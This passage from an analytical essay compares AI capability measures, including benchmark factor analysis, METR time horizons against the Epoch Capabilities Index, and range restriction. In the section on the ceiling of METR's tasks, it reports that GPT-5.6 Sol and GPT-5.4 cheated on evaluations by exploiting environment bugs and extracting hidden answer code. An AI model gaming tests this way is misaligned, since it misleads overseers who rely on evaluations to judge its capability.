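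Zhu calls F1 agentic and work-realistic, F2 academic knowledge, and F3 physics and hard reasoning. All four economic benchmarks load most heavily on F1, so they would have satisfied the third hypothesis if parallel analysis had kept that factor. The factors correlate at 0.67 and 0.72, so the benchmarks still have a great deal in common.

The agentic label for F1 fits Terminal-Bench and GDPval well. But AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test without multi-step tasks, loads on F1 more heavily than either τ benchmark does. Each of the three knowledge tests loads most heavily on a different factor, which is hard to explain if the factors represent subject matter.

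F2 and F3 may partly reflect difficulty instead. GPQA Diamond and IFBench, which have the highest loadings on F2, were becoming too easy for the best models. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from its index in June for that reason, and dropped GPQA Diamond for the same reason in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). CritPt, which almost defines F3, is so hard that most scores are close to zero. Scores bunched at either end of the scale could produce a separate factor, as may have happened with the two easy tests in Maimon and colleagues' table.

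### Removing the release-date trend

To measure how much of the shared variation follows release date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and repeated the factor analysis on what was left. This follows Kearns's approach to correcting for model size.

If two benchmarks correlate at r with each other, and at a and b with release date, the correlation after this adjustment is

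r′ = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For example, if r = 0.79 and both benchmarks correlate with date at 0.65, then r′ = 0.64. Much of the correlation would remain after controlling for date.

On the real data, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold. The interval around the fall includes zero. The threshold was based on a misreading of Kearns's results, which Zhu reports but did not correct after the fact.

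The share also depends on the number of factors and the extraction method. A single factor would hold 100% of the common variance by definition, but Zhu's solution has three. Their squared loadings add up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor holds 74.5% of the total. If the first factor were the largest dimension of common variance, the second could hold no more than about 0.91, the second eigenvalue of the whole table. It holds more because Zhu extracted the factors by maximum likelihood, which gives extra weight to benchmarks with little unique variance and need not put the largest dimension first. The largest dimension holds roughly 9.4 of the 10.45 units, or 90%.

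Zhu's checks support the higher figure. The share was 94.5% with rank correlations, 91.8% with log-odds of the scores, and 90.2% after Zhu kept one configuration of each base model, which removed only seven of the 96 rows. In that smaller table, the date adjustment lowered the share by 24.1 points, enough to pass the threshold. Because this result depends so much on seven rows, it is weak evidence of how much of the general factor follows release date.

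Zhu calls the dominant factor "substantially a release-date artefact", which is too strong. Release date explains about half of the variance in that factor, and part of the date trend is real progress, as Zhu also says. If later models really are more capable, removing the trend removes some of the capability that the benchmarks measure.

### Predicting the benchmark that was left out

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), an earlier attempt at prediction, compared benchmarks one at a time. According to Zhu, its occupation-level benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as generic benchmarks did in most comparisons, but the comparisons covered only ten models.

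Zhu instead took each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. The 96 configurations were split into five groups, and the predictions for each group came from a regression fitted to the other four. Zhu re-estimated the factors each time, so the models being predicted had no influence on them. The scores have a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1:

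| Predictors | Typical error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| First rotated factor alone | 0.950 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors, plus other facts about the model | 0.438 | 80% |

The plain average provides most of the predictive power. Replacing it with three factors reduces the unexplained variance by about a sixth. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this would raise the share of model pairs ranked correctly from about 84% to 86%.

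The methods section gives the first factor alone as the baseline for the headline comparison, while the results table and the appendices give the average. The headline figure matches the average, which is the stronger baseline. The reported gain is a difference in mean squared error, and 0.474² − 0.433² = 0.037, the headline figure. Against the first factor, the gain would have been about 0.72.

The way Zhu calculated the factor scores explains the first factor's poor result better than Zhu's own interpretation, which is that the economic signal lies in the secondary factors. The calculation uses weights that suit uncorrelated factors, but these factors correlate strongly, so the score for F1 leaves out most of what F1 shares with F2 and F3. The poor result is therefore not good evidence that economic performance has little to do with general capability.

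If all three factors correlated at 0.7, for instance, the score would be proportional to

F1 − 0.41 × F2 − 0.41 × F3

A model one standard deviation above average on all three would get only 0.18, while a model equally far above average on F1 alone would get 1, so the general factor has mostly cancelled out. A linear regression on all three scores can add it back, which is why the three together predict so well.

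This may also explain why the advantage reverses with other kinds of regression. The main result uses ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Elastic net, another linear method, gave almost the same gain, 0.036. But three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks with random forests (−0.23) and gradient boosting (−0.18). These methods build decision trees, which repeatedly split the models into groups, each time at a cut-off on one input. A tree needs many splits to approximate a sum of three inputs, and 96 configurations are enough for only a few. The linear methods were also more accurate with the average alone, so the reversal is not strong evidence against additional factors.

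The gain was 0.026 for GDPval, 0.028 for Terminal-Bench v2.1, 0.056 for τ³-Banking and 0.038 for τ²-Bench, the only one of the four whose interval includes zero. Zhu partly attributes this to limited coverage, but τ²-Bench has scores for 413 of the 421 configurations, far more than the other three, and all four tests used the same 96 configurations.

Near-duplicate configurations do not explain the result either. With one row for each of 89 base models, the overall gain was 0.038. The gain grew with the number of factors, from 0.021 with two to 0.059 with five. But Zhu did not report a result for a single factor extracted on its own. Such a factor could beat the plain average by giving more weight to the more informative benchmarks, so some of the gain may not require a second dimension.

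The three-factor predictions were closest for GDPval, explaining 88% of the variance. Even so, Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick scored furthest below theirs.

### How both verdicts can be true

The prediction test can pick up any information that the average misses, even from a dimension too small for parallel analysis to keep.

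Parallel analysis keeps one factor in the artificial table with two groups of benchmarks. Yet separate averages for the two groups explain 74% of the variance in an economic benchmark, compared with 66% for a single average of the other eleven benchmarks. That gain is about twice the one Zhu found.

A real economic group could therefore have produced both of Zhu's results, but so could other kinds of structure. Three factors also predicted the eight remaining benchmarks better than the average did. Zhu concludes that the whole set has more than one dimension and that the economic benchmarks reflect this without forming a distinct factor. But the gain on the other eight doesn't rule out an economic group, because separate averages also improve predictions for the other eight benchmarks in the artificial table, from 74% to 76%.

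The design's largest weakness is that it kept the other economic benchmarks among the predictors. Terminal-Bench Hard helped to predict its successor, and τ²-Bench helped to predict τ³-Banking. The 77% and 81% therefore do not show how well question-answering scores predict agentic ones. In the artificial table, the eight other benchmarks alone would explain only 57% of the variance in an economic benchmark. Zhu describes withholding the whole economic group as "the sharper test we did not run". PACE excluded agentic tests from its predictors, but it chose individual questions to suit each target.

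The results also come from one leaderboard on one day. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0 and τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software workflows. Version 5.0.1 of the index, described in Artificial Analysis's methodology, contains none of the four economic benchmarks in the form that Zhu analysed. Repeating the study on the current index would test whether the same pattern appears with different agentic tasks.

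### A protocol for new benchmarks

Zhu proposes that benchmark builders run both tests on a new benchmark. The first removes the release-date trend from all the scores and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. The second predicts the new benchmark's scores from the other benchmarks and checks whether several factors predict its scores better than the average does. According to Zhu, a benchmark that passes both tests measures something additional, while one that passes neither only measures the general trend again.

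The second test doesn't quite fit that purpose. Its predictors all come from existing benchmarks, so it can only detect abilities those benchmarks already share. A benchmark of a completely new ability could fail, because no combination of the old scores would predict the new part. A near-copy of an existing benchmark could pass easily if that benchmark already differed from the rest. To show that a benchmark adds something, its developers would need to show that adding its scores to the existing ones better predicts some outside result, such as performance in real work.

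## Task-horizon length and the general capability index

Most agentic benchmarks score a model by the percentage of tasks it completes, which depends on how hard the tasks are. A time horizon expresses the result in a more familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person. METR, which developed the measure, has published horizons for several models that also have an ECI, so one can check how closely the two agree.

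### From human working time to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a Python script that does it.

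METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the durations of its successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human attempts.

Each agent (a model in its harness) then attempted every task about eight times. METR counted each run as a success or a failure, with human performance as the pass mark on tasks that give a continuous score. It then fitted a curve for each agent:

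p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. This is the curve from item response theory, except that human working time fixes each task's difficulty in advance. Item response theory usually estimates difficulty from the test-takers' results.

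For example, METR (2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes in a table published in January. The average β on these tasks is about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* A one-hour task is 1.83 doublings shorter than 214 minutes, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.6 × 1.83) = 75%. An eight-hour task is 1.17 doublings longer, which gives 33%. To find the 80% horizon, set the curve equal to 0.8:

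log₂ h − log₂ t = ln(0.8/0.2) / 0.6 = 2.31

The 80% horizon is about 43 minutes, which is 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon of 214 minutes. That makes it about five times shorter, in line with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

If instead every minute of a task carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 32% of the 50% horizon. The actual gap is larger, which suggests that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives more direct evidence. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

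A horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### Comparing horizons with the ECI

The fitted curve measures ability as the logarithm of the horizon, so this is the natural quantity to compare with the ECI. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0, a difference of 24.2 points. Their horizons in METR's January table are 3.5 and 214 minutes, which are 5.93 doublings apart. A straight line through the two models therefore has a slope of

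24.2 / 5.93 = 4.1 ECI points per doubling

OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147.1, which is 21.3 points above GPT-4's, so the line predicts a horizon of about 131 minutes. METR measured 121 minutes.

A fourth, much rougher comparison is possible for GPT-6 Astra, which has an ECI of 166. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that it can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The table compares the ECI's predictions with those of a second line, also drawn through GPT-4 and GPT-5, that uses only release dates:

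| Model | ECI | Reported horizon (95% interval) | Predicted from ECI | Predicted from release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | used to draw the line | used to draw the line |
| o3 | 147.1 | 121 minutes (74 to 201) | 131 minutes | 126 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 minutes (117 to 480) | used to draw the line | used to draw the line |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | about 40 hours | 54 hours | 22 hours |

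The ECI's prediction for o3 is 8% too high, slightly worse than the prediction from the release date. The test is also easy, because o3 is only 2.9 points below GPT-5. With the line anchored at GPT-5, any slope between 1.9 and 32 points per doubling would put the prediction inside o3's interval. That range somewhat overstates the uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues point out that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves every model's horizon in the same direction, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the separate intervals imply.

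The ECI predicts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon more closely than the model's release date does. But METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, much shorter than the 148-day doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. With the 89-day doubling time, the release date alone would predict about 75 hours. The work-week figure also comes from a new set of tasks.

A better way to separate the ECI from release date is to look at a period when the ECI didn't rise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. In METR's January table, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the original. The line based on release dates predicts about 11 minutes, well above 7.5, the upper end of that estimate's interval. On these tasks, the horizon stayed flat along with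 the index. But METR's older set of tasks showed an increase from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes between the same two versions, so the result depends on the choice of tasks.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb, based on more of METR's models, that the 80% horizon doubles about every five ECI points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24.2 points apart, so the rule implies a 29-fold increase in the 80% horizon, while the 50% horizon actually rose 61-fold. Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons (207 and 204 days), so the choice of success rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even among models with known horizons, the conversion from ECI points to hours is uncertain by about a factor of two over this range.

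The two organisations may also have tested different configurations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports the value of 150 for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and METR chooses its own settings and harness.

### Why the agreement flatters the general factor

Comparing the ECI with the time horizon is circular because the horizon is one of the index's inputs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR. A fairer test would refit the index without METR's results, and preferably without any agentic benchmark, before comparing the two. Even then, both measures rise with release date, so they could fit well without a common cause.

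METR's tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the ECI includes many programming benchmarks. The line could therefore reflect programming ability as easily as general capability.

The agreement between METR's time horizon and the ECI is unsurprising, because converting scores to hours adds little information about how models compare. METR's original tasks range from one second to 30 hours, or almost 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would add about six percentage points to the share of tasks completed. The logarithm of the horizon is therefore close to a rescaled version of the raw score on METR's tasks, and it should track the ECI about as well as other benchmarks do.

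Still, METR's tasks require skills that answering a single question doesn't. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. In 12 of the GPT-4 failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of the o1 failures. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early (16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4). The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the counts aren't strictly comparable. They suggest that the ability to recover from mistakes improved over the same period as question-answering scores, but not that one improvement caused the other.

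### Estimating horizons that METR has not measured

METR takes at least one or two weeks to measure a model's task horizon, and it doesn't measure some models at all. Others have therefore estimated the missing values from the benchmark scores that developers publish at release.

One such attempt, in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to the ECI's data, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ARC-AGI-2, and refitted the capability scale on ten agentic or hard reasoning benchmarks. The forecaster then fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon for eight models released after o3, giving more weight to the most capable. The line closely matched the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but both horizons were among the data used to fit it.

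For the new models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, the forecast depended heavily on which benchmark scores were available. The only benchmark with scores for both was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.3 Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The predicted horizon was still much higher for Opus 4.6, largely because of its strong result on ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster distrusted this prediction and suggested about 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex.

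Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including an exceptionally high one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding this model lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. As a result, GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, even though neither model's scores had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, with an estimated time horizon of 11 hours.

Soon afterwards, METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, which it later corrected to about 12. The forecaster's adjusted guess was therefore too low by more than a quarter. That error is small given the width of METR's own intervals, but the refit had ranked two leading models based on a third model's score on a visual puzzle test. With only a handful of scores per model, a one-dimensional index cannot show whether a surprising result reflects the model's general capability or something specific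 to that benchmark.

Horizons estimated from coding tests show a similar problem with absolute values. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench tasks were too short, because the estimates were for an engineer who already knew the code. Horizons estimated from WeirdML doubled about every five months but were almost four times as long as METR's.

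By November 2026, task horizons extrapolated from the ECI were far longer than any measured directly. Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. Naam compares such estimates with measurements from inside AI companies. Models reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his adjustments for faulty tasks and tools) and nine minutes at Google. The horizons implied by the ECI were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

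This discrepancy comes partly from whose time is counted. METR bases its horizons on the time taken by contractors who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would take a contractor between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The ECI-based estimate is about nine hours (33 times 16 minutes), which is still roughly two to seven times as long. Unclear goals and the lack of an automatic check on real work are plausible reasons for the remaining gap. Even among METR's original tasks, models did worse on "messier" ones of the same length.

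### Horizons in other kinds of work

In 2025 METR checked whether its results carried over to other domains. It used nine existing benchmarks that had some estimate of how long each task takes people, along with public scores for many models. When only a total score was available, METR assumed the same β as on its own tasks (0.6) and solved for the horizon that would produce that score.

| Domain | Horizon of the best models in 2025 | Rate of improvement |
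|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured by a different method | doubling about every 20 months |

The large divide in this table is between computer use and the rest. GPQA, whose questions each take a single answer, has a horizon in the same range as METR's agentic software tasks, while the agentic computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena have far shorter ones. This again suggests that agentic benchmarks don't form one group. Some of the gap may come from poor tools for controlling a computer. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, though this doesn't obviously explain WebArena, where models can read the page as text.

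At 4.1 ECI points per doubling, a 40- to 100-fold difference in horizon length equals 22 to 27 points, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A model with GPT-5's general capability would therefore have a horizon on computer use about as long as GPT-4's on software.

A single general factor can produce such a gap between domains. Suppose every model's computer-use horizon were one-fiftieth of its software horizon. The two would correlate perfectly on a logarithmic scale, and a single capability would explain both. In the ECI's terms, computer-use tasks would be harder than software tasks of the same length. Different doubling times are also compatible with one factor, since each domain can have its own slope. Evidence against a single factor would have to come from models that rank differently in different domains. METR's trend lines don't test this because they follow only the best model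 at each date.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts, and some estimated horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark. In some domains the measure fails altogether. On VideoMME, the length of the video hardly affected success, probably because, as METR suggests, a longer video doesn't require more steps to answer the question. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether o1 could do it.

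### What a point or an hour is worth

The linear relationship between the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon also depends on how each scale defines its units. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, a one-unit difference represents the same amount anywhere on the scale. There are good reasons to doubt that either measure is an interval scale.

The distances between ECI scores depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. On any given benchmark, a rise from 50% to 88% therefore counts for twice as many units as a rise from 27% to 50%. If the curves could take any rising shape, one could stretch or compress any part of the capability scale and adjust the curves to compensate, without changing any predicted score. Only the order of the models would be fixed.

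Minutes have a true zero and equal intervals, but equal intervals of time need not be equal intervals of capability. METR's corrected horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5. Most people would find the logarithmic description more sensible, and research on human test-takers gives it some support, since completion times tend to grow by a constant factor as tasks get harder. This is a reason to adopt the logarithmic scale as a convention, but METR's data do not require it.

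The fitting procedure can also distort the scale. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, even though no result gets worse. This happens because METR fits one curve to the whole range of task lengths. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, so removing them makes it steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The ECI and the task horizon may not be fully independent evidence of a speed-up in 2024, because part of their agreement may come from how researchers built the tests. Models were then moving from METR's single-step tasks to its longer ones, which seem to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. The ECI was also gaining new mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks, whose slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of the old ones. Both changes would make steady progress look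 faster.

The objection does not affect the order of the models, so rank correlations between the ECI and the horizon still hold. Predictions for new models also largely hold, as long as the new models fall within the range of the old ones. The objection is much more serious for extrapolation, which depends on the relationship staying linear beyond that range.

### The ceiling of METR's tasks

METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 had timed human attempts. The change lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Applying the full 20% cut to GPT-5 alone would raise the slope of the line from 4.1 to 4.3 points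 per doubling. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Near this ceiling, cheating can matter more than ability. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and normally counts it as failure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR treats those runs:

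| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which corresponds to about 19 ECI points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The gap was smaller in an earlier case. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item, gives 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count.

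METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's capability from the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, and concluded that it was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This was a reasonable use of general capability, but it means the model can't be used to test whether the ECI predicts horizons.

METR replaced the task set on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. Faisal puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months.

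Progress was weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that a model with a time horizon of one work week can't necessarily do every task of that length. It is harder to tell whether judgement depends on the general factor, because if every model fails at designing evaluations, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with the ECI.

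## Whether the factor survives among models of similar size and date

A correlation falls when the models compared differ little in ability. This effect, called range restriction, matters because people choosing a model usually compare ones that are about equally good.

### How a narrower range lowers a correlation

Suppose general and agentic scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r. The best straight-line prediction of a model's agentic score is then r times its general score, and the scatter around that line has a variance of 1 − r². Now suppose an analyst keeps only models with similar general scores, so that the standard deviation of those scores falls to u. The line and the scatter stay the same, but the general score now accounts for r²u² of the variance in agentic scores instead of r². The correlation becomes

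restricted r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

| Remaining spread in general scores (u) | Full correlation 0.90 | Full correlation 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The formula used earlier for Krakauer's release periods would give a steeper fall in the correlation, from 0.90 to 0.45 at the smaller spread. That formula assumes that the models differ less in an underlying ability behind both tests, while the one used here assumes that the analyst selected models on one of the two scores. Personnel researchers use this selection formula in reverse to estimate a correlation among all applicants from data on the people hired.

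For leading models, a spread of 0.3 times the full spread is realistic. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are about 40 ECI points apart, and if models were spread evenly over that distance, those within 12 points of one another would have 0.3 times the full spread. Release dates give another estimate. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. If this is treated as an ordinary correlation, 1 − 0.88² = 23% of the variance in capability remains among models released at the same time. Their standard deviation is therefore about 0.47 times that of all models, and a correlation of 0.90 would fall to 0.70 among them.

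A correlation of 0.5 among frontier models is thus compatible with a strong general factor. But a high correlation across six years of models doesn't show that the factor distinguishes models released around the same time. Two benchmarks that each correlate with release date at 0.88, and share nothing else, would correlate with each other at 0.88² = 0.77. Epoch AI warns of this effect for benchmarks with sparse data over long periods. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a 0.93 correlation between its capability measure and the ECI across 504 models, but concedes that almost any competent measure would pass this check.

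### Removing model size

Kearns examined how much of the general factor is due to model size. He used 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Their scores cover 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. The subtasks include spotting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and tracking objects as people swap them. All are multiple-choice, and none is agentic.

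Before any adjustment for model size, the average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask's scores as a function of the logarithm of parameter count, subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. The fit was best for a subtask about humorous misspellings of names (R² = 0.52) and worst for a logic puzzle about who is lying (0.12). After the adjustment, the average correlation was 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Some pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated. Parallel analysis supported six factors instead of five.

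Three quarters of the average correlation therefore remained after the adjustment. This is the most direct evidence that a general factor persists among models of similar size, at least on question-answering tests. It doesn't establish the same for models of similar date, because the adjustment didn't remove differences in training data and methods. Kearns also kept every model with complete scores, and the leaderboard's models have only 64 distinct architectures, so many are probably closely related.

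Kearns himself draws a different conclusion. In his ordinary factor analysis, the first factor held 72% of the common variance, and log parameter count explained 47% of the variation in it. He calls this factor "illusory", a proxy for size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two parts:

ln((x − c) / (1 − x)) = Lf + e

f = w log n + remainder

Here x is a model's score on a subtask, c the score from guessing, f the model's position on five factors, n its parameter count, and w the effect of size on each factor. The other symbols are those of the ordinary factor model. With this model, the dominant factor split into several smaller ones. But it split in almost the same way when Kearns used the log-odds and left size out:

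| Version | Share of common variance held by the largest factors |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72%, 16% |
| Log-odds, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Log-odds, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Nearly all of the split therefore comes from the change of scale rather than the size term. The split also doesn't remove the general dimension, because a general factor can reappear as a correlation between rotated factors, as in the artificial example with two pairs of tests. The new factors may correlate with one another. Log size explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in the largest three, and size alone would make them correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

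Including size improved both the Bayesian and Akaike information criteria. This shows that parameter count is related to the scores, as the fitted curves had already shown. But more than half of the variation in the first factor is unrelated to size, so the improvement isn't evidence that the factor is only parameter count.

Kearns's held-out predictions point the same way. He left out each subtask in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask and predicted the top 20%. Averaged over the subtasks, the squared errors on the log-odds scale were:

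| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Five principal components | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

Parameter count did worst on all 19 subtasks. If the other subtasks only reflected size, they would have predicted no better than size does.

The advantage of the structured model over principal components is much less certain. The structured model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the average gain comes from one subtask, which involves working out when a person was free to go somewhere. Without that subtask, the average error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

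### Recent models on agentic benchmarks

The available samples of models are far smaller for agentic tests. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about scientific papers. The agent starts from one paper and must follow citations to the one or two papers that contain the answer. It can search, list sections and read them, using at most 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points' worth of tool calls. Every model had the same tools and limits.

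Park and colleagues then compared the results with publicly reported scores on other benchmarks. They give no confidence intervals, but anyone can calculate approximate ones from the number of models. Fisher's transformation turns a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For a correlation of 0.70 from 15 models, z is 0.87 and its standard error 0.29. The 95% interval for z is 0.30 to 1.43, which converts back to correlations of 0.29 to 0.89.

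| Benchmark compared with AgentHop | Models | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 15 | 0.73 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 14 | 0.72 | 0.31 to 0.90 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.29 to 0.89 |
| NL2Repo (writing whole code repositories) | 10 | 0.70 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 10 | 0.67 | 0.07 to 0.91 |
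| SWE-Bench Pro | 12 | 0.46 | −0.15 to 0.82 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 10 | 0.38 | −0.33 to 0.81 |

These intervals are slightly too narrow for rank correlations, and they don't account for errors in the scores. Some scores are for a closely related model because the exact model had no published result.

Park and colleagues attribute the two low correlations to the specialised subject matter of SWE-Bench Pro and BrowseComp. They conclude that AgentHop measures a distinct ability to find and combine evidence across papers. The intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. If each correlation came from a separate sample, a difference the size of the one between 0.70 and 0.46 would need about 60 models per sample to reach statistical significance. Using the same models for both correlations would reduce that number somewhat, but not to 12.

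A single model also accounts for most of the contrast. Gemini 3 Pro came first on AgentHop with 89%, but was near the bottom of the models compared on SWE-Bench Pro and BrowseComp. Leaving it out gives correlations of about 0.75 with Terminal-Bench, 0.75 with SWE-Bench Pro and 0.80 with BrowseComp. The ranking of the benchmarks therefore depends on one model, though the higher figures aren't better estimates, because removing the model that fits worst always raises a correlation. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 73% of the AgentHop questions without tools, far more than any other model, so much of its lead may come from knowledge from its training.

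The 15 models in the comparison scored from 24% to 89% on AgentHop, and across this wide range the rank correlation with Terminal-Bench is 0.70. Within narrower ranges the correlation is close to zero, at 0.09 among the six models with the highest AgentHop scores and 0.07 among the other nine. Nearly all of the overall correlation therefore comes from the difference between the stronger group and the weaker one.

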